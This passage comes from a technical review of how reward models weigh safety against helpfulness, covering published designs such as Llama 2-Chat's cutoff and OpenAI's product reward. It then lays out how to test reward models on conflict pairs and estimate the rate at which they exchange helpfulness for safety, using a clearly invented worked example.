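In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) also vary the weights by prompt, for models that handle both images and text. They warn that seemingly harmless prompts can lead to harmful responses, particularly when accompanied by a risky image. To train their reward model, they had GPT-4o rate each response from −2 to 2 on helpfulness and on harmlessness, and choose one of five pairs of weights. A query mainly about helpfulness can get a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, so harm has no effect on the combined score. A neutral query gets 0.5 on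 each, so a two-point lead in helpfulness outweighs a one-point lead in harmlessness.

Wen and colleagues then adjust the weights according to how consistent GPT-4o's ratings are. GPT-4o gives each response five sets of ratings, and the weight shifts towards whichever quality the ratings agree on more. This keeps the reward model from settling on a few fixed weights, but it also moves weight away from harmlessness when the ratings agree that a response is helpful and disagree about whether it is harmful. Such disagreement is likely when the harm is borderline.

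### Using only one score for each prompt

Some designs go further and use only one of the two scores for each response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. Every general prompt belongs to either the safety dataset or the helpfulness dataset, and only the matching model scores its responses.

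On a safety prompt, then, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a lower safety score, and on a helpfulness prompt, no amount of safety can make up for a lower helpfulness score. If the bathroom question were in the helpfulness dataset, the advice to mix the two products would win if it scored even slightly higher on helpfulness. The helpfulness model also scores only the final answer, while the safety model scores the reasoning as well, so harmful content in the reasoning for a helpfulness prompt doesn't directly affect the score.

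On safety prompts, DeepSeek adds two other rewards to the safety score, one for correct formatting and one for keeping the reasoning in the intended language. The language reward is the share of words in that language. If safety scores run from 0 to 1, a response with a safety score of 0.9 and a language score of 0.6 gets 1.5 points from the two, while one with a safety score of 0.6 and a perfect language score gets 1.6. Language consistency can therefore outweigh safety, even though helpfulness has no influence on these prompts.

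Assigning prompts in this way remains common. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores responses to harmful prompts with OpenAI's moderation tool and responses to harmless prompts with a general reward model. It reports that separate rewards gave a better trade-off between safety and refusals than a single preference reward for all prompts. It counts ambiguous prompts, which have both innocent and dangerous readings, as harmless, so only the general reward model scores the responses, even though a fuller answer may well be less safe. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses different rewards for harmful and benign prompts, replacing the safety reward model with one that discourages refusals when the prompt is benign.

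All of these designs depend on sorting prompts correctly. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI compared automatic and human labels for safety-related prompts. Human annotators wanted some form of refusal for 15% of the prompts that had been automatically labelled as ones a model should comply with. Many of those prompts may be borderline, but a wrong label in a design like DeepSeek's removes the safety score completely.

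### Cutoffs on safety

A cutoff addresses the problem of the harmless-looking prompt, because it applies to the response itself. Meta used one in 2023 when training Llama 2-Chat, a chat model. It had a reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, both with scores between 0 and 1, and it combined them as follows:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe responses, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15, the combined score was the safety score.
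- In all other cases, the combined score was the helpfulness score.

Meta then rescaled the result, which doesn't affect the order of the responses.

The rule resembles a threshold ranking, but it puts safety and helpfulness scores on one scale. For example, on a prompt without a tag, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a combined score of 0.14. A safe response with a safety score of 0.95 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 passes the cutoff, so its combined score is 0.05 and the unsafe response ranks higher.

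The unsafe response ranks higher here because the safe response is so unhelpful. The rule ignores how helpful the unsafe response is. This can happen only when the safe response's helpfulness score is below 0.15, since no response under the cutoff can score higher than that. The safe responses at risk are therefore the least helpful ones, such as a bare refusal.

The cutoff's accuracy matters more in practice. According to Meta, 89% of responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of unsafe responses scored below 0.15. On prompts without a tag, the other 45% are scored on helpfulness alone. An unsafe response with a safety score of 0.20 and a helpfulness score of 0.90 therefore beats a safe one with 0.95 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness. A higher cutoff would catch more unsafe responses, but also more safe ones.

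On tagged prompts, the rule is stricter than a lexicographic ranking, because the response with the higher safety score always wins and helpfulness doesn't break ties. Helpfulness may still affect the safety score, because about 10% of the data for Meta's safety model came from helpfulness comparisons. Meta found that this mix improved the model's accuracy when both responses in a pair were safe. Meta also excluded from the safety data any pair in which an annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, whereas ArmoRM's training has no such filter.

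The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a cutoff that avoids most of the trouble with mixed scales. Qwen3Guard is a model that classifies text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The Qwen team used it in a reward together with a separate helpfulness score, h:

- If the reasoning or the final answer is unsafe, the reward is h or −10, whichever is lower.
- If the response is a refusal, the reward is h or −5, whichever is lower.
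- For any other response, the reward is h.

Helpfulness can't lift an unsafe response above −10, so any safe response with a helpfulness score above −10 outscores it. For instance, a bare refusal with a helpfulness score of −3 gets −5, which is still higher than −10. But the formula puts no lower limit on helpfulness, so a safe response with a helpfulness score of −12 would score below an unsafe one at −10. Such cases should be rare, because the caps make sense only if ordinary responses score well above −10.

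This rule gives any unsafe response with a helpfulness score above −10 a score of exactly −10, whether the response contains a slightly risky tip or a complete plan for an attack. As with every cutoff, an unsafe response that the classifier misses keeps its full helpfulness score.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which the company used for GPT-5, aims to make responses as helpful as possible while adhering strictly to its safety policy. That describes a threshold ranking. The reward in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, however, is a product:

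reward = h·s,

where the helpfulness score h and the safety score s both run from 0 to 1. A response that fully complies with the policy has a safety score of 1, and a severe or definite violation has a score of 0. Borderline and minor violations fall in between.

A response with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. It can't beat a safer response, but it can tie with one that is completely unhelpful. With a weighted sum, the same response would keep all the points it earned for helpfulness.

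With the product score, helpfulness can still outweigh safety for borderline violations. A response with h = 1.0 and s = 0.5 scores 0.50, while a perfectly safe one with h = 0.4 scores 0.40. The less safe response scores higher when it is ahead in helpfulness by a larger factor than it is behind in safety, so a response that is half as safe must be more than twice as helpful.

With a product score, the gain in helpfulness needed to offset a small loss in safety therefore depends on the ratio of helpfulness to safety, and it grows as safety falls. Near h = 0.8 and s = 0.8, offsetting a loss of 0.01 in safety takes a gain of about 0.01 in helpfulness. Near h = 0.8 and s = 0.1, it takes about 0.08. The veto also largely works when the safety scorer is slightly wrong. If the scorer gives a severe violation 0.02 instead of 0, the reward is at most 0.02, and any perfectly safe response with a helpfulness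 score above 0.02 wins.

The definition of helpfulness also favors safe responses, because a response can earn a high score either by fulfilling the request or by explaining a refusal and offering constructive alternatives. If doing the latter raised the safe response's helpfulness score in the example from 0.4 to 0.6, it would beat the borderline violation by 0.60 to 0.50. A perfectly safe response always wins if its helpfulness score is higher than the other response's safety score. The order of a conflict pair therefore depends on how highly the helpfulness scorer rates refusals, as well as on the safety scorer.

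OpenAI may have intended this tradeoff between helpfulness and safety. The paper describes a smooth penalty that grows with the severity of the violation, and it reserves intermediate safety scores for low-severity cases. But a reward that lets some violating responses score higher than safe ones isn't a strict constraint, and how much safety it gives up depends on where the scorer draws the line between borderline and severe violations.

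### Choosing weights to match a ranking

A weighted sum can guarantee that safe responses beat unsafe ones if safety is a yes-or-no score. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SAFE-PRO, a method that trains models to ask a clarifying question when a request with an image might be dangerous. Its reward is

1.0·safety + 0.2·helpfulness − 0.3·over-refusal + 0.05·efficiency.

Safety and over-refusal are each either 0 or 1, and helpfulness ranges from 0 to 1. Efficiency is higher when the model asks fewer questions. With the paper's limit of three questions, the formula gives values between 0 and 1.5.

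The paper claims that safety "strictly dominates" in this reward, and the arithmetic supports it. The lowest possible reward for a safe response is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.70, and the highest for an unsafe one is 0.2 + 0.075 = 0.275. Any safety weight above 0.575 would be enough under the bound H/δ from the first section, because the other terms together can shift the reward by at most 0.575 and the smallest safety gap that counts is 1.

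However, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether each response is safe. If it mistakes a dangerous response for a safe one, that response gets full points for safety and can rank first because of its helpfulness. The yes-or-no safety score makes strict priority possible, but it doesn't distinguish degrees of harm. If two responses are both correctly marked unsafe, the more harmful one ranks higher when it is also more helpful and the efficiency scores are equal.

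Another approach is to state the desired ranking first and then look for weights that produce it. Mu and colleagues start with a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, without any potentially unsafe requests. To its score they add a weighted sum of features:

total = helpfulness score + w₁·φ₁ + w₂·φ₂ + …

Most of the features are probabilities that a simple statement about the response is true, such as that it contains an apology, judges the user or complies with the request. A language model grader estimates these probabilities. The remaining features are the probabilities that the response belongs to each of five classes, ranging from "ideal" to disallowed content.

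The target ranking comes from a written policy. If a prompt calls for refusal, a brief and polite refusal ranks first, flawed refusals come next, and a response with the disallowed content is last. If the model should comply, a helpful answer ranks above a refusal. Mu and colleagues generated four responses of varying quality for each of about 6,700 prompts and fitted the weights with a hinge loss:

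loss = max(0, 1 + total(worse) − total(better)).

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. Below that, it equals the shortfall.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 3 points and a refusal 1 point. If the fitted features add 1.5 to the refusal and subtract 1.5 from the harmful answer, the refusal scores higher, 2.5 to 1.5, and the loss is zero. But if the helpfulness model gives the harmful answer 4.5 points on another prompt and the refusal still gets 1, the same adjustments leave the harmful answer ahead, 3.0 to 2.5. Once the weights are fixed, the features can change the total only by a limited amount, whereas the helpfulness score has no upper limit.

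Mu and colleagues check the combined reward before using it for training. They count how often a less-than-ideal response scores above the ideal one on held-out prompts. Adding the features greatly reduced these errors. The measure is close to a reversal rate, but it leaves out comparisons between two less-than-ideal responses. A judgmental refusal and a full harmful answer are also a conflict pair, and a reward could misrank many such pairs without raising the reported error rate.

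The features also depend on the grader. The largest grader was right on 93.63% of the statements researchers had labelled by hand, and the smallest on only 43.78%.

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, with 1 for an ideal response, −1 for disallowed content and the other classes in between. If the grader classifies both responses with certainty, a harmful answer beats an ideal refusal only when its helpfulness score is more than 2 points higher. In a second version, with weights ten times as large, the gap must be more than 20 points. Larger weights make it rarer for a harmful answer to win, but they also magnify the effect of the grader's mistakes, including those that favour a refusal where the model should have complied.

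### What each rule guarantees

The counterexamples in the table apply the published formulas to invented scores, and none appears in the papers. Most use a lead just large enough to reverse the order, and all assume that the scores and labels are accurate.

| Rule | What it guarantees | Smallest counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, without the verbosity correction | The safer response wins if the safety weight is above 1/(1 + δ) | With a safety weight of 0.3 and a safety gap of 0.8, a lead of 0.35 on the other objectives wins by 0.245 to 0.24 |
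| Pragma-VL's weight labels | At equal weights, the safer response wins if its lead in harmlessness is the larger one | At equal weights, a two-point lead in helpfulness beats a one-point lead in harmlessness |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Helpfulness has no effect on safety prompts | On a helpfulness prompt, a dangerous response wins with any lead in helpfulness |
| Llama 2-Chat, tagged prompts | The higher safety score wins | None |
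| Llama 2-Chat, other prompts | A response with at least 0.15 on both scales beats any response below the safety cutoff | An unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 beats a safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.13 |
| Qwen3Guard's combined reward | A safe response with a helpfulness score above −10 beats any unsafe one | An unsafe response at −10 beats a safe one at −10.1 |
| OpenAI's safe-completions | A response with a safety score of 0 never wins | 1.0 × 0.5 beats 0.49 × 1.0 |
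| SAFE-PRO | A safe response beats any unsafe one | Of two unsafe responses, the more harmful one wins with any lead in helpfulness, if efficiency is equal |
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | The safer response wins if its lead from the features is larger than the other's lead in helpfulness | If the features favour a refusal by 3 points, a harmful answer wins with a helpfulness lead of 3.1 |

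## How is a test with conflict pairs built?

The counterexamples in the previous section use invented scores. To find out whether a real reward model produces such scores, a tester can give it many conflict pairs, count how often it ranks the less safe response higher, and check how that count changes as the helpfulness gap grows. Most of the work is in preparing the pairs, because a wrong label can look like a reversal.

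### Finding conflict pairs in public data

The most convenient source is PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from Peking University. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes 265,000 question-and-answer pairs built from 44,600 prompts, with responses written by small models based on Meta's Llama. Annotators, assisted by GPT-4, marked each response as safe or unsafe and gave each unsafe one a severity level. Minor harm requires no outside intervention, moderate harm requires professional or government intervention, and severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources. For pairs of responses to the same prompt, annotators also judged separately which response was more helpful and which was safer.

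To extract conflict pairs, a tester keeps the rows where those two judgements favour different responses. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), which presents a method for balancing two objectives when choosing among responses, applied this filter and also required the two responses to differ in severity. This left 3,552 of about 90,000 pairs, or roughly 4%. Some of these pairs set a moderately harmful response against a severely harmful one, so there may be even fewer conflicts between a safe and an unsafe response.

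Pairs of one safe and one unsafe response are more common than that. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) counted 51,166 of them among more than 300,000 pairs in an earlier version of the dataset, about one in six. If the share is similar in the later version, the safe response is usually also the more helpful one. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how to pay through an intermediary. The other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer, and annotators rated it both safer and more helpful.

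A tester also has to leave out pairs that the reward model saw in training. ArmoRM's gating layer was trained partly on a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF, and Safe RLHF's models come from the same research project as that dataset. For these models, using new prompts is the safest way to avoid overlap with the training data.

### Labels that mislead

The "safer" label only compares two responses, and both may be harmful. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini classify the responses in 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. It judged 82.2% of the responses labelled safer to be unsafe. They kept only the 6,962 pairs (16.0%) in which the preferred response was safe and the other was unsafe.

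In one discarded pair, the user asks how to hide a license plate to steal gas. The response labelled safer discusses hiding the plate in the trunk, while the other only asks whether anything would help. A reward model that scores the second response higher may be right, but a test that relies on the label would count this as a reversal.

The automatic judge makes mistakes too. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on 93% of 200 responses from their experiments. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it labelled an unsafe response safe. Some "safe" responses in a filtered dataset will therefore be harmful, so people should check a sample of the final pairs, including pairs that the reward model appears to rank correctly. Checking only the apparent reversals would remove errors that lower the model's score and leave those that raise it.

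Under the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines, annotators also had to choose a safer response when both responses had the same severity, unless their content was very similar. In one published example, a user wants to break into a government database, and both responses recommend targeted phishing emails. Annotators rated both as severe harm, then labelled one more helpful and the other safer. The labels make this a conflict pair, but the responses differ so little in safety that the pair reveals almost nothing about a reward model's priorities.

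The *Holistic Automated Red Teaming* paper reports that its safety reward model got worse when the training data included pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. Inspection showed that it was often hard to tell which response in such a pair was safer.

*BeaverTails* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset behind ArmoRM's safety labels, reports that annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a response was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two responses was less harmful and 62.39% on which was more helpful. This is another reason why a tester should define the safety gap by the safe and unsafe labels and the severity levels, and should have several people rate helpfulness again.

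A change of rubric can also flip labels. BeaverTails counts a refusal of a harmful request as safe, because the response removes the risk. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for judging text against written policies, notes that many moderation rubrics treat the intent of the request as relevant to safety. Under such a rubric, a perfect refusal can be labeled unsafe. Judges should be instructed to count only the risk that the response adds.

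Overall preferences can't replace separate labels for safety and helpfulness, because people don't always prefer the safer answer. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians compared pairs of medical answers and also rated each answer for safety. In 19.8% of votes, the preferred answer did not score better on any available safety rating. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where GPT-4o-mini judged 87.2% of the rejected responses to be safe. In one case, a user asked for a senator's home address, and the annotator preferred "Sure, what's your question?" to a refusal.

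### Real conflicts and empty ones

Even with accurate labels, two scores can disagree about a pair for trivial reasons. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) distinguish informative conflicts, which involve a trade-off, from uninformative ones, which arise between two responses of the same kind. They scored responses with Safe RLHF's public reward and cost models, reversing the sign of the cost so higher means safer. The table gives the score gaps for four of their pairs.

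| Request | More helpful response | Safer response | Helpfulness gap | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | Gives an address | Refuses | 10.09 | 45.38 |
| Help with a phishing website | Refuses, then offers help with a legitimate site | Refuses and warns of legal consequences | 16.87 | 6.19 |
| Emotional manipulation | Bare refusal | Bare refusal | 1.98 | 2.62 |
| A senator's home address | Refuses | Refuses with the same ending | 0.25 | 2.69 |

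Vu and colleagues count the first two pairs as informative and the last two as uninformative. A reward model that prefers the "wrong" refusal in either of the last two hasn't made a dangerous choice, so these pairs don't belong in a reversal rate. A minimum gap of five points would remove them, but four pairs are too few to justify a general cutoff. The *Holistic Automated Red Teaming* paper required safety ratings to differ by at least three points in the extra training pairs it built.

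The phishing pair shows that the size of the score gaps isn't all that matters. Its gaps are large, but both responses decline to help with the crime. A lexicographic ranking based on these scores would choose the refusal with the higher safety score, whereas a threshold ranking would choose the one that offers a legitimate alternative.

λ, Safe RLHF's weight on cost, also affects the two informative pairs differently. The response with the address loses when λ is above 0.22, while the refusal with a legitimate alternative loses only when λ is above 2.73. At λ = 1, the combined score would pick the response that a threshold standard favors in both pairs. At λ = 4, it would still rank the response with the address lower, but it would also prefer the less useful refusal in the phishing pair.

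Conflicts made up 50–60% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that Vu and colleagues' method selected for labelling. The method selects pairs on which the policy model's current preference is expected to be wrong for at least one objective. That preference can't match both objectives on a conflict pair, so the method tends to select conflict pairs, and their share of the selection isn't an estimate of how common conflicts are.

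### Why conflict pairs need company

A reward model that always favours short refusals would score perfectly on pairs that compare a refusal with a harmful answer. A useful test therefore includes four kinds of pair.

| Kind of pair | Example | Response that should win |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against unsafe, in conflict | A refusal against a helpful answer that gives out a home address | The safe one |
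| Safe against unsafe, in agreement | Useful legal advice against poor instructions for bribery | The safe one |
| Both safe | A refusal with a legitimate alternative against a bare refusal | The more helpful one |
| Both unsafe | A plan for a deceptive protest against a plan for armed revolt | The less harmful one |

The agreement pairs measure the reward model's ordinary error. In these pairs the safe response is both safer and more helpful, so a trade-off can't explain why the model scores it lower. If the model gets 8% of these pairs wrong, a reversal rate of 8% on conflict pairs is weak evidence that helpfulness is outweighing safety.

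The pairs in which both responses are safe expose a model that rewards refusals rather than safety. They also help distinguish a threshold ranking from a lexicographic one, as the phishing pair does. For a simpler check, a tester can use pairs in which both labels favour the same safe response. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) selected 9,733 such pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF for training and evaluation.

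The "DPO-safe-first" baseline in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) ranks two responses by helpfulness when both are safe and by harmlessness otherwise. This rule can supply the expected winner for most of the table.

There is less agreement on how to rank two unsafe responses. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) also sorts pairs into four classes by safety, but when both responses are unsafe it prefers the less helpful one, on the grounds that detailed harmful information is worse. This usually gives the same ranking as severity labels. The rankings differ when a vague response is more dangerous, for instance because it leaves out a warning, and the severity label is the better guide in those cases. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tests whether models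 can order responses by severity. From Safe RLHF's data, it used only pairs in which annotators preferred a response because it was safer, and left out those in which they preferred it because it didn't refuse.

### Grading the gaps

PKU-SafeRLHF records which response is more helpful but not by how much, which is too little information for this test. When the helpfulness gap is small, a lexicographic ranking and a weighted sum that gives safety a fairly large weight will both rank the safer response first. The tester can distinguish them only on pairs with a wider gap, and so has to know which pairs those are.

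A workable way to measure the helpfulness gap between two responses is to rate each on a five-step scale, with a written description of each step, and subtract the ratings. A language model can do most of the rating if people check a sample. The *Conformal Arbitrage* paper had GPT-4.1 score each response's helpfulness from 0 to 1 while ignoring policy concerns. Without that instruction, a judge may give a harmful answer a lower helpfulness rating because it is harmful, which shrinks the gap in conflict pairs.

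The ratings must not come from the reward model under test. If its helpfulness head overrates long answers, for example, and the tester uses that head to measure the gap, the error becomes part of the measurement and the test can't detect it. If the model combines its scores in a fixed weighted sum, plotting the combined score against those scores would also only recover the published formula. For the same reason, Vu and colleagues' scores couldn't serve as independent grades in a test of Safe RLHF.

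The three severity levels, with "safe" as a fourth step, make a usable scale for the safety gap. The boundary around minor harm is the least clear. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on their labels recognised 85% of the responses labelled moderate but only 47% of those labelled minor.

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, uses a finer scale, from −3 for the most harmful responses to +3 for the safest. Bare refusals get 0 or 1, and refusals with stronger guidance get 2 or 3. The negative half suits this test well, but the positive half partly measures helpfulness, so a refusal with good advice can beat a bare refusal on both safety and helpfulness, leaving no conflict to test. A tester could avoid this by treating all scores of 0 or above as equally safe.

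On openly harmful prompts, the two gaps tend to grow together. In the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines' bomb-making example, a response becomes less safe as it becomes more accurate and informative. Suppose each extra step of helpfulness adds half a step of harm, and the reward model's score takes three steps of helpfulness to offset one step of harm. The safe response then scores higher however large the helpfulness gap is, so a compensatory ranking looks lexicographic.

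To fix this, the test can hold the harm constant while the rest of the unsafe response improves. In the bathroom-cleaning example from the previous section, every unsafe response could contain the same advice to mix two products that give off toxic gas when combined. One version would offer nothing else, another would add two good tips, and a third would add a complete cleaning routine. The safe response would be the same in every pair.

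The tester should also control for length and formatting. Under the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines, annotators should prefer the response with more relevant information, and a bulleted plan when the user asks for a plan. The more helpful response will therefore often be longer and more structured, and a reward model that scores bullet points highly may appear to be trading safety for helpfulness. The effect of length can be large. When *Preferred, Not Safer* split its data by length, the correlation between preference and harmlessness was 0.25 for the short group and −0.14 for the long one. The tester can match the two responses in length and layout, or write each response in several styles, as the benchmark RM-Bench does.

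### What each rule predicts

The tester then plots the reversal rate for the graded pairs against the helpfulness gap, with a separate line for each size of safety gap. The table shows the shapes to expect if the labels are accurate. The column for safe responses assumes that one response is slightly safer than the other.

| Rule | Safe against unsafe | Both safe |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | Flat at 0% | Flat at 0% |
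| Threshold | Flat at 0% | Flat at 100% |
| Weighted sum | Rises with the helpfulness gap, later for wider safety gaps | Rises in the same way, but early, because the safety gap is small |
| Cutoff that misses some unsafe responses | Flat at the share it misses | Flat at 100% |

If a reward model uses a weighted sum, its preference in each pair should flip from the safer response to the more helpful one when the helpfulness gap reaches the exchange rate times the safety gap. Human ratings never match the model's scores exactly, so some pairs flip early and others late, and the share of pairs that have flipped follows an S-shaped curve instead of a sudden step.

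The last row of the table matters because a reward model that misses harm can have a high reversal rate without trading safety for helpfulness. Llama 2-Chat's cutoff, for example, misses 45% of unsafe responses, so on prompts without a safety tag the curve should stay near 45% whether the helpfulness gap is small or large. A curve that rises with the gap suggests that the model is trading safety for helpfulness.

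Two designs need a different plot. OpenAI's reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, so the order of two responses depends on the ratios of their scores, and the tester should divide the scores instead of subtracting them. ArmoRM's weights vary with the prompt, so one curve would average over many exchange rates. Openly dangerous prompts and innocent-looking ones should have separate curves, since the safety weight may be much lower for the innocent-looking ones.

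### Estimating the exchange rate

If the curve rises, a logistic regression can estimate the exchange rate. This is a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, here whether the less safe response wins. With Δh for the helpfulness gap and Δs for the safety gap, it takes the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·Δh − c·Δs,

where p is the probability of a reversal. The regression finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the observed results. A larger b means that helpfulness has more influence, and a larger c means that safety does. One extra step of safety gap lowers the right-hand side by c, and c/b extra steps of helpfulness raise it by the same amount. The exchange rate is therefore c/b. If a is close to zero, reversals reach 50% when Δh is about c/b times Δs.

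The tester can add the difference in length as another term to check whether length still matters after matching. The tester can also estimate a separate effect for each severity level, because the step from minor to moderate harm may count for less than the step from moderate to severe.

The regression assumes that helpfulness and safety trade off at a constant rate, and it will usually return a number even if they don't. A cutoff that misses 45% of unsafe responses would give a value of b near zero and a meaningless ratio, so the plot has to come before the regression. Noisy ratings also distort the result because they tend to pull b and c towards zero, especially the coefficient for whichever gap the raters measured less reliably.

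When there are no reversals at all, the regression has no finite solution. The result is then a limit instead of an estimate.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a reward model ranks the safe response first in all 300 conflict pairs. If its true reversal rate were p, the chance of seeing no reversals would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A true rate of nearly 1% is therefore still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. By the rule of three, the upper limit on an event's rate after n independent trials without the event is about 3/n. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 pairs with no reversals.

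The pairs have to be independent, so each should come from a different prompt. To build a larger dataset from BeaverTails, Kumar and colleagues matched every safe response to a prompt with every unsafe one, up to 50 pairs per prompt. This gave 45,175 pairs from 4,617 prompts, or nearly ten per prompt. At that ratio, 300 pairs would come from about 31 prompts, and a reward model could pass by luck if it happened to handle those few prompts well.

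The limit also applies only to the mix of pairs in the test. If just 50 of the 300 pairs have the widest helpfulness gap, the limit for that group is about 6%. Those pairs are the most likely to produce a reversal, so they should make up the largest share of the sample.

No number of pairs can prove that a ranking is lexicographic. Suppose a model scores each response by adding its helpfulness to 20 times its safety, with both running from 0 to 1. The less safe response can win only when the safety gap is below 0.05. If every pair in the test has a safety gap of at least 0.25, the model ranks them exactly as a lexicographic ranking would. If a helpfulness gap of 1 fails to offset a safety gap of 0.25, the tester can conclude only that the exchange rate is above 4 units of helpfulness per unit of safety.

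Economists face the same difficulty in discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people repeatedly choose between options that differ in several respects, such as the risk, price and waiting time of a medical treatment. A common check for lexicographic choice looks for respondents who always pick the option that is best in one respect, often called non-traders. Some may refuse to trade at all, but others would have accepted more risk for a bigger discount than the survey offered, and others may have looked at a single feature to finish faster. Offering a wider range of prices helps to identify the second group. A tester of reward models can likewise use pairs with a wider range of differences in helpfulness, and can ask far more questions than a survey respondent would tolerate.

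### An invented dataset, from counts to verdict

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester collects 600 conflict pairs, one per prompt. Each pair has a safe response and a more helpful but unsafe response of similar length. The helpfulness gap runs from one to four steps. The safety gap is one step for minor harm, two for moderate harm and three for severe harm. Each combination of helpfulness gap and safety gap has 50 pairs, and the table shows how many of them the reward model reverses.

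| Helpfulness gap | Minor harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| 2 | 25 | 6 | 1 | 32 of 150 (21%) |
| 3 | 37 | 13 | 2 | 52 of 150 (35%) |
| 4 | 44 | 25 | 6 | 75 of 150 (50%) |

The tester also runs 100 agreement pairs and 200 pairs in which both responses are equally safe. The model gets 2 of the agreement pairs wrong, and it scores the more helpful response higher in 184 of the equally safe pairs. Ordinary error is therefore far too small to explain the reversals, and the model does not generally score refusals higher.

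The reversal rate rises with the helpfulness gap at every level of harm, but when the harm is worse, the rise starts at a larger gap. A weighted sum produces this pattern. The regression gives a = −0.03, b = 1.03 and c = 2.05, so the exchange rate is about 2.0 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 2.4), meaning that two extra steps of helpfulness make up for one step of harm. The ranking is therefore compensatory, and it would be false to claim that this model puts safety first.

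A test limited to severe harm and helpfulness gaps of one or two steps could have missed this, because the model reverses only 1 in 100 of those pairs. The estimated exchange rate implies that the reversal rate for severe harm would reach 50% at a helpfulness gap of about six steps, which is larger than a five-step scale can record.

Suppose a second model reverses none of the 600 pairs. Its overall reversal rate on such pairs is probably below 0.5%, and its rate for minor harm at the widest helpfulness gap is probably below 6%. If the model uses a weighted sum, its exchange rate is probably above 4 steps of helpfulness per step of harm. The model put safety first throughout the tested range, but the data can't show whether a large enough gain in helpfulness would reverse the order.

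### Finding the cause of a reversal

A reversal can come from the safety score, the weights or the rule that combines them. With a multi-objective model, the tester can tell which by recording each score and weight and then changing them one at a time.

In the ArmoRM example from the previous section, safety has a weight of 0.3, and the unsafe response leads by 0.4 on the other objectives, which is worth 0.28 after weighting. Suppose the safety head instead gives the safe response 0.8 and the unsafe one 0.7, even though human raters consider the unsafe one severely harmful. The safe response then gains only 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 from safety, and the unsafe response wins.

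The tester first replaces the two safety scores with ideal ones, 1 for the safe response and 0 for the unsafe one. Safety now contributes 0.30, which exceeds 0.28, and the order is correct, so the original safety scores caused the reversal. Raising the safety weight above 0.8 could also have fixed the order, but it would have amplified the safety head's errors on other prompts.

If the prompt had looked harmless and the safety weight had been 0.1, the safe response would have lost even with ideal scores, because safety would contribute 0.10 and the other objectives 0.36. The tester then tries the weight that the gating layer gives to openly dangerous prompts. If that weight is 0.5, the safe response wins 0.50 to 0.20, so the problem is in the weights.

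Sometimes neither change helps. Suppose the gating layer never gives safety a weight above 0.3, and the unsafe response leads by 0.5 on the other objectives. Even with ideal safety scores and the maximum safety weight, the safe response gains only 0.30 from safety, while the unsafe response gains 0.35 from the other objectives. A threshold rule applied to the same scores would rank the safe response first, so the combination rule causes the reversal, and more safety data would not fix it.

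The tester should also check the helpfulness score. In the earlier Llama 2-Chat example, an unsafe response beat a safe one because the safe response scored only 0.05 for helpfulness. If human raters found the safe response reasonably useful, the helpfulness head is undervaluing careful answers, and the safety score may be correct.

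## What have tests with conflicting responses found?

No published study appears to have tested Safe RLHF's cost model or ArmoRM on pairs with graded helpfulness gaps. *Conformal Arbitrage* is the nearest in design, and its 3,552 conflict pairs would suit such a test, but they were scored by GPT-4.1 rather than a reward model. Vu and colleagues published Safe RLHF's separate scores for a few conflict pairs as examples but did not report a reversal rate. Pandit and colleagues tested the cost model on single responses. In one of their comparisons, it rated two safe responses as unsafe, scoring them 0.80 and 0.70, while their own model scored them 0.05 and 0.35.

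Most of the remaining evidence comes from public benchmarks that pair refusals with harmful answers and measure how often the harmful answer scores higher. Nobody rated how helpful the responses were, so these benchmarks can't show whether harmful answers would outscore refusals more often if they were more helpful.

### Refusals against compliant answers

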